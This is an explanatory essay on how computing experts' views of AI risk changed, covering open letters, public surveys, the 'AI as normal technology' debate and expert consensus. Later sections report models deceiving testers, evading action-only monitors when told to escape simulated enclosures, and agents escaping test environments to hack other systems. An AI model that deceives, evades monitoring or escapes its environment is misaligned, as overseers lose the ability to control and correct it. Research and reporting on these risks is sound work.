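Moshe Vardi signed the 2015 research letter, the pause letter and the extinction statement, but his signatures do not necessarily show a growing fear of superintelligence. He told Struckman and Kupiec that he "disagreed with almost every line" of the pause letter. He valued it as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said that AI was too important to leave to the free market.

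Vardi had a similar reason for signing the extinction statement. In *AI Will Take Our Jobs But SPARE Our Lives*, he told the podcaster Liron Shapira that his main issue was "not necessarily the extinction" but society's lack of control over the technology. After first declining to give a number, he put the chance of human extinction by 2050 at less than 1%. He gave a 50% chance that people will be "screwed", by which he meant mass unemployment, political resentment and a loss of the habit of thinking hard. He had been warning about automation and jobs for over a decade, and the issue still kept him awake.

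Vardi did change his mind about one thing during the conversation. He had always pictured "doom" as an AI deciding to get rid of people. When the talk turned to nuclear weapons, he said he was revising his beliefs, because a crisis between the United States and China might get out of control if AI ran the nuclear forces. Alan Bundy had feared a similar accident from Reagan's missile shield.

Eric Horvitz was one of the first people outside OpenAI to see GPT-4. In *A Moment in Time for AI*, Horvitz (2024) recalls that Microsoft was studying an early version in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT was released. The model's behaviour led him to seek permission to show it, while it was still confidential, to experts in other fields. He had said in 2015 that he didn't think people would lose control of AI, but in 2023 he signed the statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside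 pandemics and nuclear war.

Horvitz may nonetheless have thought extinction unlikely. In 2015 he had wanted research on loss of control even if the risk was very small, and a small chance of extinction could justify making its prevention a global priority. In the 2024 essay he listed the recognized risks of AI as threats to media integrity, biosecurity, fairness, reliability, privacy and security, and did not mention extinction. He also wrote that scientists had a "poor understanding" of what AI systems can do. He seems to have publicly ranked the risk of extinction higher in 2023, but he has given no probability that would show whether he also thought it more likely.

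Bart Selman and Alan Mackworth, both former presidents of AAAI, signed both the pause letter and the AAAI presidents' letter, which did not request a pause. The letters are compatible, since a person can want a temporary halt and also want universities to have better access to AI models. But treating the presidents' letter as the moderate answer to the alarmists puts the same two people on both sides. Mackworth's concern lasted. He called AI "a Trojan horse" in UBC Magazine, and three years after the letters he was still discussing how to regulate it, in UBC Computer Science's *Can Canada constrain AI?* (2026).

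### Do the warnings distract from present harms?

The pause letter's first footnote cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper about the harms of large language models. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) responded in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as marking AI-generated media, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They wrote that it was "dangerous to distract ourselves" with imagined utopias and apocalypses.

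In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell responded that they wanted people to pay attention to the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They objected to the letter's phrase "powerful digital minds" because it shifts responsibility from companies to machines, and they wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their products do. Reuters reported in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that four experts whose work the letter cited had expressed concern about it.

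Gebru and colleagues overstated their case when they wrote that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms they listed, because the letter warned about propaganda and proposed legal liability for harm caused by AI. But they were right that it didn't mention the treatment of workers or the taking of data, and that its dramatic passages received most of the attention.

The editors of *Nature* made the same complaint that summer, writing that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". *Big bang, low bar*, a paper responding to them, quotes this line and records that the subject had by then reached the White House and Downing Street.

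In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings about existential risk draw attention away from present harms. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines about AI's threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were and how much they would matter.

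Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which people still thought much more likely. In the second experiment, they lowered the rated impact of present harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but this narrowly missed significance after a correction for the number of tests. The effect did not appear in the third experiment, which was larger.

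This is good evidence against the idea that members of the public have a fixed amount of worry to divide up, but much weaker evidence about governments and funders, whose time and money are limited. A minister who spends a year organizing a summit on extinction can't spend that year on a law about data labelling. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction and treats the effect on agendas, funding and regulators as an open question.

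*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reviewed the wider record and judged the claim that extinction warnings distract from immediate concerns "largely unsupported", because attention to those concerns had not fallen and had sometimes grown alongside the warnings. That doesn't settle the matter, since attention might have grown faster without the warnings. But critics who make this claim should be able to point to a law or a grant that failed because of the warnings.

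Criticism continued in 2025, when *Humanity in the Age of AI* called talk of existential risk "speculative ideology" and urged governments to deal immediately with lost jobs, bias and concentrated computing power. The interviews with people who had signed an alarming letter suggest that signers and critics had more in common than this language implies, because most of those interviewed had signed out of concern about much the same problems.

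### Can an argument change an expert's mind?

In 2022, before ChatGPT's release, the researcher Vael Gates presented the standard arguments for existential risk to around 100 AI experts and asked for their views. Gates found that machine-learning researchers preferred material written by others in their field, with more technical detail and less philosophy. This may partly explain why *Superintelligence*, a philosopher's book, had so little effect on the field, and why Hinton, a machine-learning researcher, was harder to ignore.

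Severin Field used 42 of these interviews to draw up nine statements for his own survey, which he described in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. Of the 1,090 people he invited, 111 responded. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, a sixth worked in industry and a tenth were AI safety researchers. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

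Respondents fell into two clusters. Those in the first saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to agree that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn off an AI that behaved badly, and that others overstated the catastrophic risks. They also wanted AGI sooner than those in the second cluster, who saw AI as a potentially uncontrollable agent and expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. LeCun would fit easily into the first cluster and Hinton into the second.

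Some respondents in both clusters thought the subject deserved attention. Although 43% of respondents thought people overstated catastrophic risks, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about them. At least a fifth must therefore have held both views, a position similar to the one Dietterich and Horvitz took in 2015.

Field also asked how well respondents knew certain AI safety ideas, including *instrumental convergence*, Bostrom's point that very different goals lead to the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. About 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and 21% knew it fairly well or better. Many experts who rejected Bostrom's conclusion may therefore never have examined his reasons for it.

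Respondents who knew AI safety ideas were more worried. Among those familiar with *scalable oversight* (supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought that people could always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it.

His data can't show which came first, because people who are already worried about AI have more reason to read about AI safety. The ten or so safety researchers in the sample make this problem worse. They learned the terms because they chose the career, and hardly any of them thought that people could always turn an AI off. Also, only about 25 people knew scalable oversight well, so the 15% represents about four of them. The correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and agreeing that people overstate the risks was −0.23,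 so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other.

Field avoided this problem by running an experiment. He randomly assigned each respondent one of four short readings: an excerpt from Russell about aligning AI with human goals, Bill Joy's warning about new technologies in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a magazine article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Respondents rated the nine statements before and after reading.

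Respondents' answers moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. They found Russell's excerpt the most convincing. Aschenbrenner's kind of extrapolation annoyed some of them. One objected that a similar argument from the history of computer chips would predict transistors smaller than physics allows. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 for each reading, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Still, the results make it unlikely that a few pages of argument convert experts in large numbers.

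In March 2026, Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the case at greater length to an audience at Harvard. He spoke for 13 minutes, then answered objections from the moderator, Greg Kestin, and questions from the public. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, he and Kestin compared the answers that 89 people gave before and after the event. The average estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

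Nearly all the change came from non-experts. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who described themselves as experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Ten people are too few to prove much, and some of the audience may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, but the pattern matches Field's result. Arguments seem to have most effect on people who haven't yet formed a view, and most senior researchers formed one long ago, including Hinton, who changed his mind because of a working machine.

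### From a pause to a prohibition

The campaign's demands grew after 2023. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely and "strong public buy-in". The statement's signers warned of economic upheaval, lost liberties, loss of control and extinction, according to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. Hinton and Bengio both signed. Hinton had not signed the pause letter two and a half years earlier, when he still worked for Google.

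| Date | Letter | Main request | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 2015 | Research priorities | More research on making AI beneficial | Over 8,000 |
| Mar 2023 | Pause letter | Stop training beyond GPT-4 for six months | 31,810 |
| May 2023 | Extinction statement | Make extinction risk a global priority | Over 350 at release |
| Oct 2025 | Superintelligence statement | Prohibit superintelligence for now | 134,015 |
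| July 2026 | Pacing the Frontier | Develop tools to slow automated AI development | Over 1,100 |

The superintelligence statement has by far the most signatures, but it is poor evidence of computing professionals' views. The early signers included royals, television personalities and the political strategist Steve Bannon, as The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI warn superintelligence could trigger human extinction* reported, and anyone could add their name. Some sceptics could also sign easily, because a researcher who thinks superintelligence is a century away loses nothing by agreeing not to build it yet.

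The July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier* has fewer than a hundredth as many signatures but is more informative about the profession, because all of its more than 1,100 signers worked for AI companies. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. AAAI's panel was sceptical of this process, known as an intelligence explosion, in 2009. The signers, whose employers were working on it, treated it as a practical problem.

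Their request was milder than a call for a pause, since it would create the means to slow down without requiring anyone to do so. Staff could sign it whether they feared extinction or only wanted time for testing and for laws to catch up. The signers had also seen more of the technology than most outside critics. A slowdown might cost them money, so self-interest explains their signatures less convincingly than it explained those of the company heads in 2023.

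## Did the view of AI as ordinary automation survive?

People who hold the automation view regard AI as a continuation of earlier automation and software. They believe that its effects arrive gradually, that its main damage to society is to work and wages, and that ordinary engineering and regulation can contain it. Because they see AI this way, they see less need for special measures to slow its development than the AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026, who thought such measures might be needed.

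A person can accept some of these three claims without accepting all of them. An economist could expect AI to take forty years to transform most offices and still fear that a criminal will use it to shut down a hospital next month. By late 2026, the evidence supported the claim about speed much better than the claim about control.

### Vardi's warnings about work

In 2013 Vardi described an argument among economists in *The Great Robotics Debate*, published in Communications of the ACM, which he edited. Most economists had held that workers replaced by machines eventually find other jobs, perhaps after a long and painful adjustment. Vardi doubted that this would continue. He had told IEEE Spectrum that by 2045 machines would be able to do "a very significant fraction" of human work, if not all of it, and he wondered whether society was ready for half of all adults not to work. Henrik Christensen,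 a roboticist at Georgia Tech, replied that automation was still creating more jobs than it destroyed.

In *The Future of Work* (2015), Vardi asked what would happen if governments solved the economic problem, for instance by subsidizing people without jobs. He still found the prospect unappealing, because he thought people need work to live well.

Vardi applied the argument to driving in *The Moral Imperative of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Some economists had thought driving would be hard to automate because drivers can't put their skill into words. He believed AlphaGo had shown that machines could learn such skills from practice instead. Car accidents killed about 1.25 million people a year, and human error caused over 90% of the accidents. But close to 10% of American jobs involved operating a vehicle, and he expected most of those to disappear. He concluded that saving lives had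 to come first, and that the answer to the lost jobs would be "not technical, but sociopolitical".

This view included serious concern about jobs. In a talk that June, reported in Communications of the ACM, Vardi said automated driving would likely eliminate about 10 million American jobs. He expected most of the drivers to end up in worse-paid work. American factories were producing more than ever with about as many workers as in 1947, and he said real wages had stagnated for 40 years while productivity rose.

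Vardi was confident that the machines would do what their owners wanted, and worried about who would benefit. But he did not think existing labour policy was enough, and wrote that the economy would need "radical re-structuring" before billions of people could live without working. So he firmly held the claim about harm but accepted only part of the claim about control.

Vardi also did not belong to a camp opposed to AI safety. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Moshe Vardi*, describes a $69,000 grant from the Future of Life Institute's safety research programme for a summit on AI and jobs. Even the most ordinary harm from AI was an awkward subject for some computer scientists. In a later interview, *Considering the Impact of Technology on Society*, Vardi recalled being told after one of his talks on automation not to give such talks because they would be "bad for funding".

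In 2016 he expected engineers to solve the technical problems of automated driving within a decade, which was too soon. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in some cities, but people still drive most vehicles.

### AI as a normal technology

The fullest modern statement of the automation view is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, without drastic policies or a technical breakthrough. They don't mean that it is trivial, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

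Their argument about speed depends on separating the invention of a method from the development of products that use it, and both from adoption by people and organizations. A company can release a better model much faster than its customers can reorganize to use it. Factory owners gained little when they first replaced steam engines with electric power. The large gains came about 40 years after Edison's first power station, once owners had rearranged their factories around production lines and changed how they trained and hired workers.

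Narayanan later divided the process into four stages. These examples come from his slides for a World Bank conference, *AI as Normal Technology*, and from his keynote at the machine-learning conference ICML, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026):

| Stage | Electricity | AI in programming |
|---|---|---|
| New methods | Principles of electromagnetism | Large language models |
| Products | Electrical appliances | Coding agents |
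| Early adoption | Electric power in factories built for steam | Individuals making simple apps |
| Adaptation | Redesigned factories, new training and labour laws | Perhaps software tailored to each team |

Narayanan thinks adaptation takes decades and has hardly begun, even in programming.

Safety concerns slow adoption further where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tool that the health-software company Epic sold to hospitals for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which meant the doctor already suspected an infection. Outside such fields, people may be quick to try AI but still use it little. In August 2024, about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted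 for at most 3.5% of work hours.

The two authors expect a much wider range of harms than Vardi does. They expect job losses in particular occupations, but also inequality, discrimination, mass surveillance, concentrated power and damage to democracy. They think these matter far more than loss of control if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

Their argument about control accepts that AI will probably keep getting more capable. There are then two ways to prevent a disaster: keep capable systems from gaining too much power, or make sure that powerful systems want what people want. People who fear superintelligence mostly doubt that anyone can do the former, so they work on the latter. Narayanan and Kapoor do the opposite. They would combine many safeguards that engineers already use:

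- audits before and after a system goes into use
- monitors that call in a person when something looks wrong
- circuit breakers that halt a system automatically
- "least privilege", which means giving a program access only to what its task requires
- designs that let people undo what a system has done

The same reasoning applies to misuse. A model can't distinguish a marketer's request for a persuasive email from a fraudster's, so the best defences are spam filters, secure browsers and trained staff.

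Narayanan and Kapoor also discuss a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. It might break traffic laws or steal, much like the car that raced to the airport in Dietterich and Horvitz's 2015 article. Narayanan and Kapoor think its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before trusting it with anything important.

This is a good answer for systems that fail openly, but a weaker one for a system that behaves well only during testing. The paper acknowledges that leading models have already shown some deception but considers it "a mere engineering problem", partly because developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI to detect deception.

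"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. This happened with an asteroid that astronomers briefly gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before more measurements ruled it out. The paper also leaves out military AI because much of it is classified. That is a large omission, since both Bundy and Vardi thought of nuclear forces when they imagined how AI could endanger everybody.

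### The case that AI is abnormal

The strongest reply came in 2025 from the AI Futures Project, in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group had earlier written *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems speed up AI research until they far surpass people. It expected this self-improvement to start within two to ten years.

They argued that a technology's boldest users determine how fast it spreads, while Narayanan and Kapoor had looked at the most cautious. They conceded that there were still no good AI tools for predicting sepsis, but one study found that 76% of doctors were using ChatGPT in clinical decisions, often without their hospital having decided to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor answered in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "deployment is not diffusion", meaning that having access to a tool, or using it for dull jobs such as transcribing notes,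 is different from relying on it. In another survey, only about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% a year earlier.

The AI Futures Project cares most about how AI companies, governments and armed forces use AI, so the figures on doctors don't settle the argument. An AI company can use its newest model in its own research without a regulator's permission. If AI's most important effect is to speed up that research, slow adoption by hospitals and law firms gives little protection.

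The two sides also disagree about how far AI can surpass people. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that it would not do much better than trained human teams at forecasting elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They thought that chance limits how accurate forecasts can be, and that good human teams are already close to that limit. Their critics saw no reason to think the limit was so close, because forecasters had improved greatly since the 1980s.

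Narayanan and Kapoor replied that better tools, including AI, had always raised human ability, so the proper comparison is between AI alone and people using AI. This comparison makes sense as long as the people add something. In chess, they concede, a human partner can hardly do better than to let the machine choose every move. If more kinds of work become like chess, people using AI will only be approving its decisions.

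On safeguards, the AI Futures Project contrasted ordinary cybersecurity with espionage. A company can protect itself with passwords and filters because it knows its own spam filter isn't working against it. An intelligence agency can't assume this about its staff, so it also works hard to check their loyalty. The critics agreed that audits and monitoring are useful and thought they could give people more time while AI is close to human ability, but doubted they would keep working on a system much cleverer than the people running it.

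They also attacked the idea of a speculative risk. Narayanan and Kapoor treat nuclear war as an ordinary risk, they pointed out, yet skilled forecasters have disagreed about its danger by a factor of ten. In early 2020 some people dismissed the coronavirus because nobody had yet proved that it would spread worldwide. They argued that being very uncertain about a danger is no reason to treat it as zero. This is right, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't propose to ignore catastrophes. They want research to reduce the uncertainty, and *resilience*, the ability to withstand and recover from harm wherever it comes from.

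Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer point by point because they thought the two sides' assumptions differed too much. They restated their view as a claim about causes, saying that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when companies develop it. On that reading, neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind. This protects their view from overreactions to news, but it also makes the view hard to refute before the effects arrive. Narayanan and Kapoor conceded in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if AI learned to improve itself.

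*AI is not normal technology* (2026) makes the simpler objection that even if AI's effects are gradual at first, that would not show that AI is like earlier technologies.

| | Vardi, 2013–2016 | Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025–2026 | AI Futures Project, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Speed** | Machines can do much of human work by 2045 | Decades | Self-improvement starts within 2–10 years |
| **Main harm** | Lost jobs and wages | Inequality, concentrated power and other social damage | AI that people can't control |
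| **Remedy** | Political and social reform | Many ordinary safeguards, resilience | Alignment, with safeguards to buy time |

### Jobs and output so far

In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson asked in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* whether AI was normal. He accepted the claim about speed. American growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising in jobs that had seemed easy to automate. These details come from Narayanan and Kapoor's reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026).

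Narayanan added evidence on particular occupations in his ICML keynote. A decade earlier, Geoffrey Hinton had predicted that radiologists would almost disappear within five years. Radiologists have since adopted AI enthusiastically, and their number has grown. Translators' employment has been roughly stable, although software was nearly as good as people at translation almost ten years ago. But in April 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor had listed translators among the few occupations with "substantial job losses", which weakens this example. Job counts also don't show whether pay has fallen.

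Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's job. The rest includes finding out what customers need, testing, maintenance and taking responsibility for the result, none of which AI has sped up much. This fits well with research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. They found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%.

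Unreliable agents are another part of the explanation. If an agent always succeeds at the same 70% of tasks, an employer can give it only those tasks. If it fails at random 30% of the time, somebody has to check everything it does. Narayanan's team found that most tests of agents don't distinguish between these cases. On the team's tests, leading models became much more accurate over about two years, but their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

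General-purpose agents weaken the comparison with electricity. A factory owner in 1900 had to buy equipment and rebuild to use electricity, whereas a programmer can try a new agent within minutes of its release. In Stack Overflow's polls, daily use of agents at work more than doubled in about a year. A single agent can also do many different jobs, contrary to Bundy's expectation that AI would remain a collection of narrow machines. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that new abilities now reach users instantly. They think this removes only one of several delays, because people and organizations still need time to change how they work.

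The economic record up to 2026 therefore favours the claim about speed, but it can't rule out a fast change later. The AI Futures Project expected the decisive changes to begin inside AI companies, and national employment figures would show little of those changes at first.

### Attackers don't wait for diffusion

Thompson accepted the economic argument but not the reassurance about risk, and Narayanan and Kapoor say many readers have reacted the same way. They agree that the two arguments are separate. For example, a thief could use AI to rob a bank during the years the bank needs to reorganize itself around the technology.

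Their argument about hacking depends on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more. Programs that find security flaws much faster than any unaided person have been freely available for years. Defenders adopted them too, and used them better because they had deeper access to their own systems. The two authors admit that earlier transitions were painful. At one time, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. They expect trouble again, especially for schools, hospitals and power grids with weak defences.

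The UK AI Security Institute has since reported that AI models are quickly getting better at attacking computer networks. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) describes how the institute tested two OpenAI models on its hardest simulated company network. Both broke in without human help in every run they completed. A model had first beaten the institute's small, weakly defended network only that April.

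The network in these tests had no active defenders, the testers had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. A company that used equally good AI to find and repair its own flaws might do much better. But slow adoption, though reassuring for workers, is dangerous for defenders, because a hospital that takes two years to start using AI this way would be exposed in the meantime.

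Narayanan and Kapoor oppose strict limits on who may have powerful models, because rivals and freely downloadable models catch up within months. They would use those months to improve defences, including by helping organizations that can't protect themselves, and to have companies that sell synthetic DNA tighten their checks. But they also write that the American government is bad at this kind of patient work across many agencies. The claim that ordinary policy can contain AI therefore depends on governments becoming much better at it.

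Monitoring, one of the safeguards they rely on, has also become harder. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. When testers told models to escape from weak simulated enclosures, recent models evaded detection more often than earlier ones if the monitor saw only their actions. Other methods can't yet fully replace reading a model's reasoning. Engineers may solve this problem, but that would take more than applying existing techniques in routine ways.

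Some of the harm has happened before deployment. Reuters reported in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed cases in which AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. These cases contradict the idea that AI poses risks only once people deploy it. Leslie and Rossi's 2023 proposal for ACM, to regulate AI from design onwards, fits them better than rules that cover only how AI is used.

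Such incidents do not prove that AI is beyond ordinary regulation. Governments already regulate laboratories that handle dangerous microbes, even if those laboratories never sell a product. In *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, Sinha (2026) lists a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face among the causes of that September's alarm, but argues that talk of rogue minds misdirects public concern.

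### AI that helps to build AI

In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI researchers were nowhere close to *recursive self-improvement*, the process that would drive an intelligence explosion. Narayanan was more guarded by July 2026, when he told the ICML audience that the framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, for example through self-improvement. He also said he took the companies pursuing self-improvement seriously.

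He still did not think AI would put everyone out of work. A system that improved its own design could not shorten the clinical trials a new drug needs, which often take 10 to 15 years. He expected rapid automation only of tasks whose results are easy to check, such as making a program run faster, and not of tasks that need judgement, such as choosing a good research question.

His group tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer them. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the papers' original authors judged the results and rejected both.

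The agents suggested some impressive ideas, then dropped them after trying them on poor data. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within the first day. When they found weaknesses through their own automated reviews, they mostly added caveats. Both stopped with more than half of their budget for AI use unspent.

The test was small, and the judges knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that their well-known position could have influenced the work. To reduce this risk, they recruited collaborators who did not all share their position, including some from the UK AI Security Institute. Companies have since released stronger models, so the failures show only where agents were weak in the summer of 2026.

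Evidence from inside a leading company counts against the view of AI as ordinary automation. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Readers can't fully check these conclusions because Anthropic withheld most of the evidence METR found most informative.

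The two findings may not conflict, because the overall speedup depends on how much of the work AI accelerates. Suppose coding and running tests take up half of a 100-day research project, and AI makes that half a hundred times faster. The project would then take 50.5 days, almost all of it spent on the half that needs human judgement, so research would go only about twice as fast. If AI sped up 90% of the work by the same factor, the project would take less than 11 days.

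A doubling is therefore compatible with both views, since it could be close to the limit of what AI can add while people do the rest, or an early point on a steep curve. The AI Futures Project predicts continuous growth that becomes extremely fast, not a sudden jump, so gradual progress so far doesn't count against that prediction. It would be most useful to measure how much of the work still needs people, and a good way would be to repeat the test on unpublished papers with each new generation of models.

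### Which claims the profession still shares

The claim about speed probably still has broad support as applied to ordinary jobs. The typical AI researcher surveyed in 2023 did not expect machines to be able to do every occupation until the next century, and in 2025 most programmers did not see AI as a threat to their own job. Narayanan and Kapoor found that people planning AI use in various industries already had views on adoption much like their own. The publisher Tim O'Reilly has endorsed Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Some people at the leading companies expect much faster change. In Import AI (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that a class of technology that "has never existed before" could arrive within two years.

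Many professionals accept that AI will damage some people's work and wages, but few seem to regard this as the main danger. Malicious use and misinformation both ranked above jobs in the UCL survey. Narayanan and Kapoor list unemployment among many social harms. Vardi comes closest to the original claim.

Computing professionals are most divided about whether people can control AI. Field's respondents split between seeing AI as a tool and as an agent that people might not be able to control. ACM's European committee thought agents that keep changing after approval required new law. In the survey that Sandle reported, a majority of AI researchers wanted to slow or stop the most advanced AI, which suggests that they doubted ordinary safeguards were enough.

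The leading advocates on each side have moved a little closer on methods. The AI Futures Project calls ordinary controls an important part of a safety plan. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research group to study the obstacles that stand between AI's abilities and their effects on the world, including the prospects for self-improvement. They favour a broad set of defences "of which alignment is only one part". They still disagree with their critics about whether those defences would hold against a system more capable than the people guarding it, and whether governments should restrict such systems before the answer is known.

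## What does the decade show about how expert consensus forms?

By 2025 computing professionals agreed much more widely that large-scale AI risk deserves study than they did about how large the risk is. For people who can't follow the technical arguments, whether to treat that agreement as evidence depends on how it came about. It is evidence about AI if researchers changed their views because AI systems surprised them, but it may be evidence mainly about the profession if they followed famous colleagues or if different people joined the field.

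### When agreement is evidence

The philosopher Boaz Miller argues in *When is consensus knowledge based?* that people should trust a consensus when knowledge is the best explanation for it. Someone who hears squeaking in the kitchen and finds chewed cheese infers that there is a mouse, because nothing else explains both so well. But agreement often has other explanations. The experts may be right by luck, like a person who reads the correct time from a stopped clock, or they may share a prejudice.

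They may also have agreed because it suited them. In 1956 leading American geneticists drafted a report on atomic radiation that hid their major disagreements about safe doses. They worried that physicists would otherwise claim to be the experts on radiation safety, and thought the public couldn't cope with scientific uncertainty.

Miller sets three conditions that together make these other explanations unlikely:

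- The experts share standards of evidence, formal methods and a basic picture of what they are studying.
- Several different kinds of evidence seem to point the same way.
- The people who agree are socially diverse, so that no single interest or bias is likely to explain their agreement.

Each condition is a matter of degree, and a consensus need not be unanimous. There is a consensus that HIV causes AIDS, for example, even though a few scientists deny it.

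There is no consensus on the probability of an AI catastrophe, because researchers' estimates vary enormously. Researchers are closer to a consensus that catastrophic risk deserves their attention, since 77% of the experts in Field's survey agreed with a similar statement.

That claim is weakest on shared standards. Physicists disagree about what quantum mechanics means, but they all use the same equations. AI researchers have no agreed calculation to settle whether the risk of extinction is closer to 5% or 50%. Even their agreement about research may be partly an agreement on words rather than meaning. Miller describes how delegates at the 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo could agree on terms such as "reproductive rights" partly because each could interpret them differently. The term "AI safety" is similarly open to interpretation, as AI Impacts' broad definition of it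 showed.

The evidence has become more varied. In 2015 the case for worrying about loss of control was mostly philosophical. Since then researchers have watched models deceive people and evade monitoring in tests. These results are much better evidence that control can fail than that a failure would end humanity. The second claim still depends heavily on arguments from a few writers, such as Good, Bostrom and Russell. Miller discusses the philosopher Alvin Goldman's warning that people who blindly follow a guru add no support to the guru's word. Researchers who check Bostrom's argument before accepting it do add support, but a count of signatures can't show how many checked.

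Social diversity is also hard to judge from a list of names. Signatories of warnings include professors, company heads and engineers, whose interests differ, but they often signed the same text for different reasons, as the interviews about the pause letter showed. Philosophers call this an accidental consensus, and the standard example is a majority in an opinion poll. A survey can show what researchers believe, but not whether they have weighed the evidence together. Society statements come closer to a joint judgement, although the geneticists' report shows that a committee can hide disagreement.

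### Looking for consensus in networks

In *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation* (2010), Uri Shwed and Peter Bearman proposed a way to detect consensus without asking experts. They mapped the papers on a question as a network linked by citations. When scientists are divided, they tend to cite papers from their own camp, and the network splits into clusters. *Modularity* measures how sharply it splits. Shwed and Bearman found that these divisions become less important as a consensus forms, for example on whether smoking causes cancer.

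Shwed and Bearman explain in *Symmetry Is Beautiful* that climate research moved in a spiral, with recent answers quickly leading to new questions, while smoking research in the 1950s kept returning to old ones. Research on vaccines and autism followed a flat path because scientists kept responding to irrelevant outside criticism. Frequent publication on a question therefore doesn't show that scientists are still divided about it.

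The method has limits. Critics argued in *Detecting Communities through Network Data* (2012) that Shwed and Bearman had treated a lack of citations as disagreement. Researchers may also cite a paper to attack it, and a field can split into clusters simply because its members specialize. *Mapping Interdisciplinary Fields* found that modularity in HIV research generally rose between 1988 and 2008 but fell sharply in the late 1990s, when two journals began labelling articles by discipline.

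Nobody seems to have applied this test to the question of whether AI could cause a catastrophe. The closest study is Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), which examines who writes papers with whom. From 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, they selected 6,442 on AI safety or AI ethics. They report that 83% of collaborations stayed within one of the two communities.

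Other figures from Roytburg and Miller make the divide look less stark. Among authors with at least two of these papers, 51% had used terms from both fields. They call the connection between the communities fragile because the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest routes from one to the other. But when they shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels at random, the figure was still 53%, so most of that concentration has little to do with the divide.

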